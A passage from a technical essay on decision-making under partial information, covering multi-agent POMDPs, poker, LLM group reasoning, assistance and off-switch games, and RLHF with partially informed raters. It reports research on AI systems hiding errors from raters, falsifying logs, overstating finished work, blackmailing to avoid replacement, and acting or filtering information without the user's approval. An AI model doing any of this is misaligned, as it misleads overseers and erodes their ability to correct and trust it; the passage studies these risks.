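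If a program enforces a rule, the agent doesn't have to remember it. For example, a mail server that rejects outside addresses works even if the agent's summary omits the rule. Developers seem to leave many rules without this protection. According to Shah and Kathrotia, one study found no matching control in the scaffold for 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files.

The last step is to give the agent the same forbidden request under different conditions:

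1. With no rule, to see how often the agent would do the forbidden thing anyway.
2. With the rule in the full record.
3. After one compaction, and again after several.
4. After compaction, with the stored rule back in the prompt.

A request is a poor test of memory if the agent refuses it even without the rule, so a mild company rule works better than a rule against something obviously dangerous. The developer should include a similar request that the rule allows, to catch an agent that refuses everything. They should also state some rules partway through the session, because a scaffold that keeps the oldest message would preserve any rule stated in it.

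If an agent refuses the request 20 times out of 20, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 refusals in a row to lower that bound to 1%. The developer has to repeat the test whenever the summarizer, its prompt or its length limit changes, even if the agent stays the same.

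## Adding other agents with their own information

Suppose two agents listen at the tiger's doors, and each gets its own report of which side the tiger is on. Each report is correct with probability 0.85. If the first agent hears "left", it gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, but it should give only 0.745 to the second agent also having heard "left". That is the probability that the reports agree, since both are right with probability 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.0225.

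If the agents have to open the same door, the first must predict the second's choice, which depends on what the second expects the first to do. The second agent assigns a probability of 0.745 to the first having heard "left" if it heard "left" itself, and 0.255 if it heard "right". The first agent therefore expects the second to assign an average probability of 0.745 × 0.745 + 0.255 × 0.255 = 0.62 to what the first actually heard. At the next level of prediction the figure is 0.56, and it keeps falling towards 0.5 with each further level.

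The first agent can no longer plan using only a belief about the tiger, because the other agent's next action depends on its own history, which the first agent has never seen.

### Cutting off the regress

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes an *interactive POMDP*, in which the hidden state combines a fact about the world, such as which side the tiger is on, with a model of the other agent. The model can include that agent's beliefs, payoffs and hearing accuracy. To update its belief, the agent predicts what the other will do, what the other will then observe and how that will change the other's beliefs.

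Since those beliefs may be about the first agent, the nesting could go on forever, so in practice modelers stop it at a fixed level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it faces, and so on. If an agent considers at most M models at each level, planning at level l takes about as much work as solving Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or a thousand for ten models and three levels.

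In the two-agent tiger game, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. An agent that listens for the tiger also hears either a creak from one of the doors or silence, and this signal is right 90% of the time. Suppose each agent has listened once, and the first heard the tiger on the left. The first agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left, along with a creak from the right-hand door. If it is a level-0 agent that assumes the other opens each door with probability 0.1, it concludes that the other has probably opened a door. Its belief that the tiger is on the left ends up at 0.896, just too low to justify opening a door. A level-1 agent can work out that a sensible partner with only one report would still be listening, so it dismisses the creak as a false alarm and its belief rises to 0.970.

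Because of the cut-off, an agent can misjudge an opponent who reasons at a deeper level than it does. Adding more levels doesn't remove the problem. An agent that fully modeled an opponent who was fully modeling it would run into the same kind of self-reference that makes some questions about computer programs unanswerable.

### One goal, separate observations

In a *Dec-POMDP*, the team model introduced earlier, each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and observations Ωᵢ and chooses actions based on its own history. The transition probabilities and the shared reward R depend on all agents' actions, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations. A *partially observable stochastic game* is the same except that each agent has its own reward function Rᵢ.

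When agents share one reward, there is a best joint policy. When their rewards differ, theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The best joint policy for a team with a shared reward is always a Nash equilibrium, but the team can also be in an equilibrium that gives it a much lower reward.

In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is right with probability 0.8. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and they receive a penalty if they split up.

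| Joint policy | Penalty of −2 for splitting up | Penalty of −20 for splitting up |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 5.36 | −0.4 |
| Both always enter the left door | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow the first rescuer's signal, which takes one message | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The signals are equally accurate in both columns, but with the larger penalty the rescuers do better by ignoring them. Following them is still a Nash equilibrium, because if one rescuer follows its signal, the other makes a split more likely by doing anything else. The team can therefore get stuck at −0.4, much like the agent that reads and writes its dates month-first.

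### Why planning for a team is so hard

In a POMDP, a planner can work out the best action for each belief separately. In a team, an agent's best action after one history depends on what the others would do after each history they might have seen by then, so the planner has to choose whole policies together. Consider a team of two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations per step. Over three steps, each agent has seven decision points, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five steps, there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

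Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A fast general method for Dec-POMDPs is therefore provably impossible, whereas one for POMDPs is only unlikely.

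Their proof encodes a very large tiling puzzle in a small problem. The environment picks two squares of a tiled floor and shows each agent the coordinates of one, a digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two choices break the rules, for example if the squares are neighbors and the tiles don't fit together. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole floor. For a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the coordinates take 40 steps to reveal, but the pattern covers more than a million squares.

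Free communication removes this extra difficulty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that if messages carry no penalty and can contain everything an agent observes, a team with a shared reward can do no better than to report every observation truthfully. Agents that share everything can still imitate any policy that involves silence or lies, because each can work out what the others would have said and done. Since all the agents then have the same history, one planner can choose actions for all of them, and the problem becomes a POMDP again, which is PSPACE-complete.

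This depends on messages carrying no penalty. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) finds that allowing communication in general does not lower the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem it studies. A penalty for sending messages also changes which ones are worth sending. In the rescue example, the message adds 6 points when the penalty for splitting up is −20 but only 0.64 when it is −2, so if sending it loses 1 point, the rescuers should send it only in the first case. Language model agents can send messages easily, but reading them fills the recipient's context window. If ten agents each pass on a record of 200,000 tokens, the recipient has two million tokens to read.

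### Opposed goals and the need to bluff

If the agents' goals conflict, sharing everything it knows may be the worst thing an agent can do, and even its actions can reveal its information. Kuhn poker is the standard small example. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check, which means passing, or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If neither player folds, the higher card wins the pot.

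Each player has six information sets, one for each card in each of two situations, and so 2⁶ = 64 policies that don't use chance. None of these is part of an equilibrium. The equilibrium policies are as follows, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α; after checking, folds to a bet | After a check, bets with probability 1/3; folds to a bet |
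| Queen | Checks; then calls a bet with probability 1/3 + α | After a check, checks; calls a bet with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bets with probability 3α; after checking, calls a bet | Always bets or calls |

Suppose the first player has the queen and checks, and the second player bets. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If the second player never bets with the jack, they must have the king, and the first player should fold. If the second player always bets with the jack, the two cards are equally likely, and calling breaks even. If the second player bets a third of the time with the jack, the probability that they have the jack when they bet is 1/4. Calling then loses 1 chip on average, the same as folding, so the first player can't exploit the bet.

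Garrido-Merchán calculates that the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium. If the second player stops bluffing with the jack and changes nothing else, a first player who notices can win an average of 1/18 per hand. If the second player instead bluffs with every jack, the first player can win 1/6. A lone agent with perfect recall never needs to randomize in this way, because nothing in its environment, including the tiger, adapts to exploit its policy.

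### Solving larger games

*Counterfactual regret minimization* finds equilibrium policies by having a program play against itself. At each information set, the program uses regret matching, the rule described earlier for the absentminded driver, but weights each action's regret, or missed gain, by the probability that chance and the other player's choices would lead there. Keeping regret low at every information set keeps it low for the whole game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the policies approaches an equilibrium, though the latest policy may keep cycling. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so cutting it to a tenth can take a hundred times as many rounds. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a variant of this method to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em.

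A program that plans from the middle of a game needs a *public belief state*, which combines what everyone has seen with a probability distribution over each player's private information, calculated from the players' policies. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has just checked. If α = 0, the first player checks with every card, so each card still has a probability of 1/3 to an onlooker. If α = 1/3, the first player always bets with the king and sometimes with the jack, so a check means the jack with probability 0.4 and the queen with probability 0.6. The rest of the hand is worth different amounts in the two cases, even though the public record is the same. The poker program ReBeL searches ahead from public belief states, much as chess programs search ahead from positions. The method assumes that everyone knows everyone's policy, which is reasonable when a program plays itself but not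 when it plays an unfamiliar opponent.

### Language models that keep facts to themselves

Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tests to study how groups pool information. In these tests, the facts that everyone has favor a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only if members share what they alone know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 such tasks to groups of language model agents. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that one route crosses a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

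Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. Human groups also did worse than individuals with all the facts, scoring 38.5% against 60.4% on three of the tasks. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% as a single agent with all the facts.

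The agents shared one goal and could talk freely, so their best policy was to report everything. They could also use the facts once they had them, since GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when the program attached all of each agent's facts to its first message. The agents seem to have failed at the step described at the start of this section, forming a belief about what the others had seen. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same facts has no reason to repeat them.

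Prompting agents to share information helped less than requiring it through a simple procedure. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when the prompt said that the agents' information differed and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Prompting one of the four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Under the procedure, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarizes the evidence and votes. On the 18 tasks, this raised three models' scores from 4–17% to 73–80%.

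Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points to the accuracy of three-agent groups and less than one point to that of seven-agent groups, although the tasks also differed. *Consilience* (2026) likewise warns that more agents or more rounds of discussion don't guarantee better decisions. All these models are at least a generation old, and the large differences between them suggest that newer ones could do much better.

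### Poker and Werewolf

Language models can beat very bad poker players. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) seated six models with one program that bet everything whenever it could and another that folded whenever it could. Over 1,000 hands, every model made a profit, ranging from 402 to 700 chips per hand. But 99.3% of their winnings came from the program that bet everything, which a player can beat just by waiting for good cards.

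Contests between models are harder to interpret. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models also played 1,000 hands. Claude won the most chips, 15,730, but ranked fifth on the average of nine measures of play, where Grok ranked first. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ranked 17 models over 20,000 hands. GPT 5.2, now an older model, came first, only slightly ahead of the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Luck can easily decide such rankings. If the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets), the average over 1,000 hands is uncertain by about 0.6 big blinds per hand in either direction, which is more than most differences in skill. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten models play 180,000 hands each, which reduces the uncertainty to about 0.05. It also played each series of deals twice with the seats swapped, so that both models had the same cards.

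A model can beat other models without playing close to equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, a second player who never bluffs does well against someone who calls every bet but loses to anyone who notices the habit. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) provides a better test because every model plays 5,000 hands against the same strong poker program and gets a score adjusted for luck.

Players in social deduction games such as Werewolf have secret roles and try to expose or mislead one another through conversation. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in Werewolf when Google added it to its public rankings. As in poker, a ranking compares how well models do against one another but doesn't measure how easily a careful opponent could infer what a model is hiding.

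### When one agent delegates to another

Many agent systems have a supervisor that splits a task among sub-agents and combines their reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists already have a theory of this situation. In a *principal-agent problem*, one party delegates work to another that knows more and wants something different. For example, an employer sees how much gold a mine produces but not how hard the miner works.

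They give two conditions, unequal information and conflicting goals. The first clearly holds, because a sub-agent reads files and tool outputs that the supervisor never sees, and the supervisor can't inspect the sub-agent's internal computation. Reading everything would fill the supervisor's context window and defeat the purpose of delegating. Unequal information can allow hidden action, as when a sub-agent skips half the files it was meant to review, and hidden information, as when a model conceals what it is like until someone trusts it with a task.

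The second condition is less well supported. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated offices where models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The models in those tests acted against people, but the paper presents conflict between a supervising model and its sub-agents as something to prepare for.

Even if the supervisor and all its sub-agents are copies of one model, their goals can differ, because a copy's goal depends on its role as well as its training. When a program learns Kuhn poker by playing itself, it plays both sides, and each side's gain is the other's loss. Similarly, if a scaffold assigns one copy to finish the code by noon and another to find every fault in it, the first has a reason to play down a problem that the second would report. Training can have the same effect if it rewards each copy for its own part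 of the work. The condition can therefore hold among copies, but whoever writes the prompts and rewards can often remove the conflict by scoring every copy on the final result.

Rauba and colleagues say that unequal information is harmless when goals match and reports are truthful. The hidden-profile tests contradict this. Each of the main groups ran on a single model with a shared goal and still lost about 50 percentage points. Leaving information out was enough to cause the loss, even without lying. In the release task, a sub-agent might truthfully report that the tests passed without mentioning that the billing tests never ran. A report form with a line for skipped tests would help, but rewarding honesty would not.

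Copies of a model can also share a goal that their user does not. If a model tends to overstate finished work, a supervisor built on the same model may accept an overstated report because it would have written the same one. The conflict is between the user and the whole system, so no arrangement of incentives among the copies will reveal it. The user needs an outside check, such as a different model or a program that compares the report with the scaffold's log.

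## Modelling a person who sees less than the agent

An agent has drafted an email to a client. It can send the email, discard it, or show it to the user and wait for a decision. Sending it gains 10 points if the user wants it sent and loses 20 if not. Only the user knows whether they want it sent, and the agent gives a probability of 0.6 that they do. Sending at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and discarding the email is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user will approve the email if they want it sent and stop it if not.

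This is a small *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI share one payoff but only the person knows what it rewards. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines such a game as a two-player Dec-POMDP. The reward function is R(s, a, a′; θ), where s is the state, a and a′ are the two players' actions, and θ represents what the person wants. The assistant never observes θ and has to infer it, mostly from the person's behavior. Both players gain when the assistant learns θ, so the best policies can include the person teaching and the assistant learning, without a separate reward for either.

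The email example follows the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017 to study whether an AI would let people turn it off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't reach the goal while it is off. In the game, the AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If acting is worth u and switching off is worth 0, a rational person allows the action only when u is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0). Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than either if u could be positive or negative. The advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more certain. If the agent thought there was a 0.95 probability that the user wanted the email sent, waiting would be worth 9.5 and sending it at once 8.5. At probability 1, both would be worth 10.

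### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files and runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has code to delete them, written for either 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows only which version is running, and the assistant knows only which version its code was written for.

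| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the user must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the user stops it. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so the user allows it. The expected payoff of always waiting is therefore (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

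Suppose the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the code is modern, the user stops it on version 1.0, which yields 0, and allows it on version 2.0, which yields +5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. An assistant that shares the user's payoff exactly can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user.

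Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to wait if it knows everything the user knows. It would be natural to conclude that informing the user more, or the assistant less, makes the assistant wait more often. Both can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the game, the user has one of three versions and the code is of type A or type B:

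| Payoff if the code runs | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always wait, and the expected payoff is 1. If the user sees the full version number, the assistant should run type A without asking and wait only with type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. A user on version 1.0 now has reason to stop type B code, but would also stop type A code if the assistant asked about both, because the two requests look the same. Always waiting would therefore give an expected payoff of only 7/6.

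In the example for a less informed assistant, the assistant fixes bugs for a programmer, who knows whether they are a novice or an expert. The assistant sees whether the code has few, some or many bugs. For a novice, letting it fix them is worth 2, 3 or 4 points. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2, because the assistant sometimes adds new bugs. An assistant that can tell all three cases apart should wait unless there are many bugs. One that can't distinguish "some" from "many" should act without waiting in both cases, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

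Communication solves the problem if the assistant can report everything it sees. If it could say "legacy" or "modern" in the File Deletion Game, it could always wait, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. But a channel that carries only part of the information can reduce waiting. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the assistant has three possible observations. Without messages, it should always wait. With two possible messages, it should wait only after the two rarer observations, which might come up 10% of the time. With three, it can report everything and can again always wait. The expected payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25 as messages are added, so a developer who looked only at the payoff wouldn't notice that the assistant rarely waits when it has two messages.

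### Hiding information from the person it helps

An assistant can also change what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person strictly more information. One observation gives more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first, by deleting parts or adding noise, without knowing the hidden state.

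In the main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant can remove versions from the list before the user sees it, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. Suppose two of the six available versions work. A user who picks at random from the full list has a one-in-three chance of success, while a user who sees only the two working versions is certain to pick one that works. The assistant has no other way to tell the user which versions work, so its best policy is to hide the four that don't.

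If the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can infer from the shorter list which versions work, which they can't do from the full list. The user therefore does better with the shorter list, and this is consistent with the theorem that free information can't hurt a lone agent. Removing a version only deletes information when considered as a single action. Under the assistant's whole policy, the shorter list isn't a less informative copy of the full one, because nobody could produce it from the full list without knowing which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game has a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

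A second reason to interfere is to learn what the person wants. Suppose the assistant will later choose computers for a user and needs to know whether the user prefers machines built around graphics chips or ordinary processors. Both machines available today have ordinary processors, so the user's choice between them won't reveal this preference. The assistant could mislabel one as a graphics machine and see which one the user picks. Here too, the assistant's whole policy interferes. The theorem still holds because the user could signal the preference by an agreed code, such as picking the first machine to mean "graphics". But a real user would just pick the better machine.

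A third reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues model this with *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person chooses the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. For example, suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the user compares an expected 4 points with 0 and chooses correctly 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. With the manual, the user chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% when it is 7, for an average of 3.86 points, so the assistant should show the summary. The gain is small and depends on this model of human error.

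They also simulated a choice among five products, where the person sees one attribute of each product and the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them. The assistant can hide products but can't send messages. If it has no private information, hiding products only lowers the average payoff. The more attributes it alone can see, the more products it should hide, up to the point where hiding more would lose too much of what the person knows. If the person chooses almost at random, the assistant should make the choice itself by hiding all but one product.

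Unlimited messages that take no time or effort would remove the first two reasons. If the assistant can write "only these two versions work", it can leave the full list alone. Avoiding the mislabeled machine also requires messages from the user to the assistant, so that the user can state the preference. Messages don't remove the third reason, which can arise even when neither side has anything private to report. In practice, reading messages takes time, and people can misunderstand them. An assistant that sends a forty-line explanation with every list may leave the user worse off than one that shortens the list without saying so.

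### Training on ratings from people who see part of the work

Developers commonly build agents with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, rather than by solving assistance games. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a program learns a reward function from their choices, and further training raises the model's score under that function. The people comparing outputs may see a final answer or a log, but not everything the agent did.

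Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what this training rewards. Let s be the full course of events in a task, G(s) its true total reward, and O(s) what the rater sees. The rater has a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what might have happened and judges the work by its expected reward under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all s′.

If training treats the ratings as judgments of what really happened, the best policy π under the learned reward maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs. But the developer wants to maximize J(π), the average of G.

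In their example, an agent has installed some graphics drivers and can now stop, try to install CUDA, or try to do so with a command that discards error messages. Stopping gives a total reward of 1, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. The −5 includes a penalty of 1 for hiding the failure, which can be varied. A rater who sees a log with no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. The table shows each choice's true average reward and its average reward as the rater sees it. "Suspicion" is the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

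| Agent's choice | True, 50% chance of success | Rated, suspicion 0.5 | True, 10% chance of success | Rated, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but it gets higher ratings if it hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent gets a higher rating than it would under the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates its work more.

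In the second case, the installation will probably fail and the agent should stop. But a suspicious rater assumes that a silent log means a hidden failure, so the ratings favor trying anyway and keeping an accurate log. This is *overjustification*, in which the rater underestimates the agent's work less, but the work is worse as a result. A student does the same by spending a whole hour with an adviser on last week's results and leaving no time to plan the next step.

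Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur under two conditions. What the rater sees must depend on events without any randomness, and the ratings must conflict with the truth, so that the learned policy is best by J_obs but not by J, while the policy they compare it with is best by J but not by J_obs. The proof rests on one identity. If E⁺ is the average overestimate under a policy and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

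J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either E⁺ has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has gone down, which is overjustification.

A similar task has a different result in an assistance game, because the assistant gains when the person makes good decisions rather than when it makes a good impression, as in the RLHF example. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, logging is off by default and an installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, so the payoff is 0. The assistant's best policy is to turn logging on, which raises the expected payoff to 0.5.

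### Correcting for what raters believe

Lang and colleagues correct for this by including the rater's belief in the model that interprets the ratings. The training program can then attribute part of a low score for a silent log to the rater's suspicion, instead of learning that stopping is bad. They tested this on four versions of two small installation tasks, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four versions, while standard RLHF found it in none.

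The fourth failed because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The ratings therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for success with errors suppressed, and a matching penalty for success without, would fit the ratings equally well, however many were collected. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three cases that worked, and the researchers attributed that result to luck.

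Modelling real raters also requires finding out what they believe. Lang and colleagues show that if the ratings leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a long task. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behavior they preferred. For example, a rater may prefer a short, risky route because they expect the trained agent to follow it perfectly. Training could then produce an agent that takes the risk and fails.

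*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes ordinary RLHF as also using a belief model, one in which raters' beliefs always match the facts. When they don't, RLHF is no longer guaranteed to learn the right reward.

Another option is to show raters more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few reviews of the full record, which take more effort, with many reviews of the visible part alone, or letting raters question the model about what they can't see. Questioning the model requires answers that raters can trust. *RLHS* (2025) has raters judge an interaction after seeing a simulation of what followed. This addresses a separate problem, in which the rater sees the whole conversation but wrongly predicts its consequences.

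### Whether trained models mislead raters

The theorem shows what training rewards, but a real training run may not produce the misleading policy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training misleads people who have 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the rate at which these people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

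Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this. They examined the code and concluded that the training setup was unrealistic and made flaws in the reward easy to exploit. In the programming task, for instance, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which an incorrect program can do. They corrected and reran only one of the experiments. It produced no evidence for the original claim, though in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* they describe their counter-evidence as not comprehensive. The original percentages are therefore weak evidence for how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

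Other experiments support the general concern, though they measure different things. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements.

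*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took copies of a model from early and late in its reinforcement learning and changed what they believed about their grader. One version of each copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders demand honesty, and another learned the reverse. The early copy broke promises and falsified logs at similar rates under either belief. The late copy did both much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and it broke an explicit promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As training went on, this model's honesty came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

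Most tests of deception examine a finished model. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that these tests reveal little about how deception changes as training continues against the same evaluator. It models training as a game between an agent and a monitor that sees only part of the evidence. The agent in this game resembles the contractor who starts reporting a pass for every build once such reports are acted on.

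### A warning the person doesn't act on

The agent may also see a danger but have no reason to mention it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a game in which only the person knows what they value and only the agent knows whether its proposed action is safe. The agent can go ahead or ask the person, who can then trust the proposal or stop it.

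In the example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. The expected payoff is +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has partly collapsed, mostly because the stack may topple into the aisle. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is damaged. The operator can't see this and assigns a probability of 0.30 to a hazard of this kind. Their expected payoff from the proposal is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so they would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking also loses 100 points for the time it takes, so the robot gains nothing by asking and goes ahead with a grasp that its sensors show is dangerous.

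The failure comes from how the operator interprets the question. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, an operator who is asked knows there is a hazard and stops the grasp. The robot gives a probability of 0.5 that the operator minds accidents enough to stop the grasp. Asking about every hazard is still worth 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points more than never asking. It is better than never asking whenever that probability is above 100/840, or about 0.12, however rare hazards are.

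The robot's questions can be useful even if it sometimes asks about safe grasps. The operator will step in if the probability of a hazard is above 0.34. If the robot also asked about half of all safe grasps, a question would still raise that probability from 0.30 to 0.46. Its questions would be too uninformative to act on only if it asked about more than 84% of safe grasps. If the operator starts out more confident that a grasp is safe, the robot has less room for unnecessary questions.

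Over several rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents. With Tong's numbers, any result of one hazardous grasp, even a normal pick followed by some instability, raises the operator's belief above 0.34. But the operator learns this way only after the robot has risked toppling the stack. Alternatively, the robot can ask a question that the operator will ignore, so that the operator takes the next one seriously. If later rounds count 0.9 times as much as the current one, always asking about hazards is better than never asking when the probability that the operator would want to stop the grasp is above 0.13.

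Tong hasn't found the best policy for combining the two kinds of learning. The model also leaves out lasting physical effects, so a toppled stack in one round doesn't block the aisle in the next. The same calculation applies to a coding agent that finds a hidden fault before changing a login system for a manager who can't read the code.

### Shared payoffs, rational people and known rules

All the assistance games above assume that the person and the AI share a payoff, but an AI trained on misleading ratings may have a different one. Even a shared payoff can leave out something that people care about. Suppose the user in the File Deletion Game loses c points whenever the assistant runs code without permission. A policy of running legacy code without asking incurs this loss half the time, so it is now worth 1.75 − 0.5c. If c is above 1, the best policy is to discard legacy code and ask only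 about modern code, for a value of 1.25. The assistant then never runs code without permission, but it still discards legacy code without asking.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that a person defending against an attacker can be strictly worse off with a well-informed AI that shares their payoff than without it. The attacker knows that the AI exists and changes strategy in response. In some games where the AI's messages are public, the AI helps the defender most by revealing only part of what it knows, because the attacker can use the rest.

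Real people also make mistakes, and an agent that expects mistakes has less reason to wait. Suppose the user in the email example makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever decision is right. When the agent is 95% sure that the user wants the email sent, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, compared with 8.5 for sending it at once. The agent should therefore wait only if the user decides wrongly less than about one time in ten. Any penalty for asking, as in the backup example, also lowers the value of waiting. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original off-switch result holds only when feedback carries no penalty.

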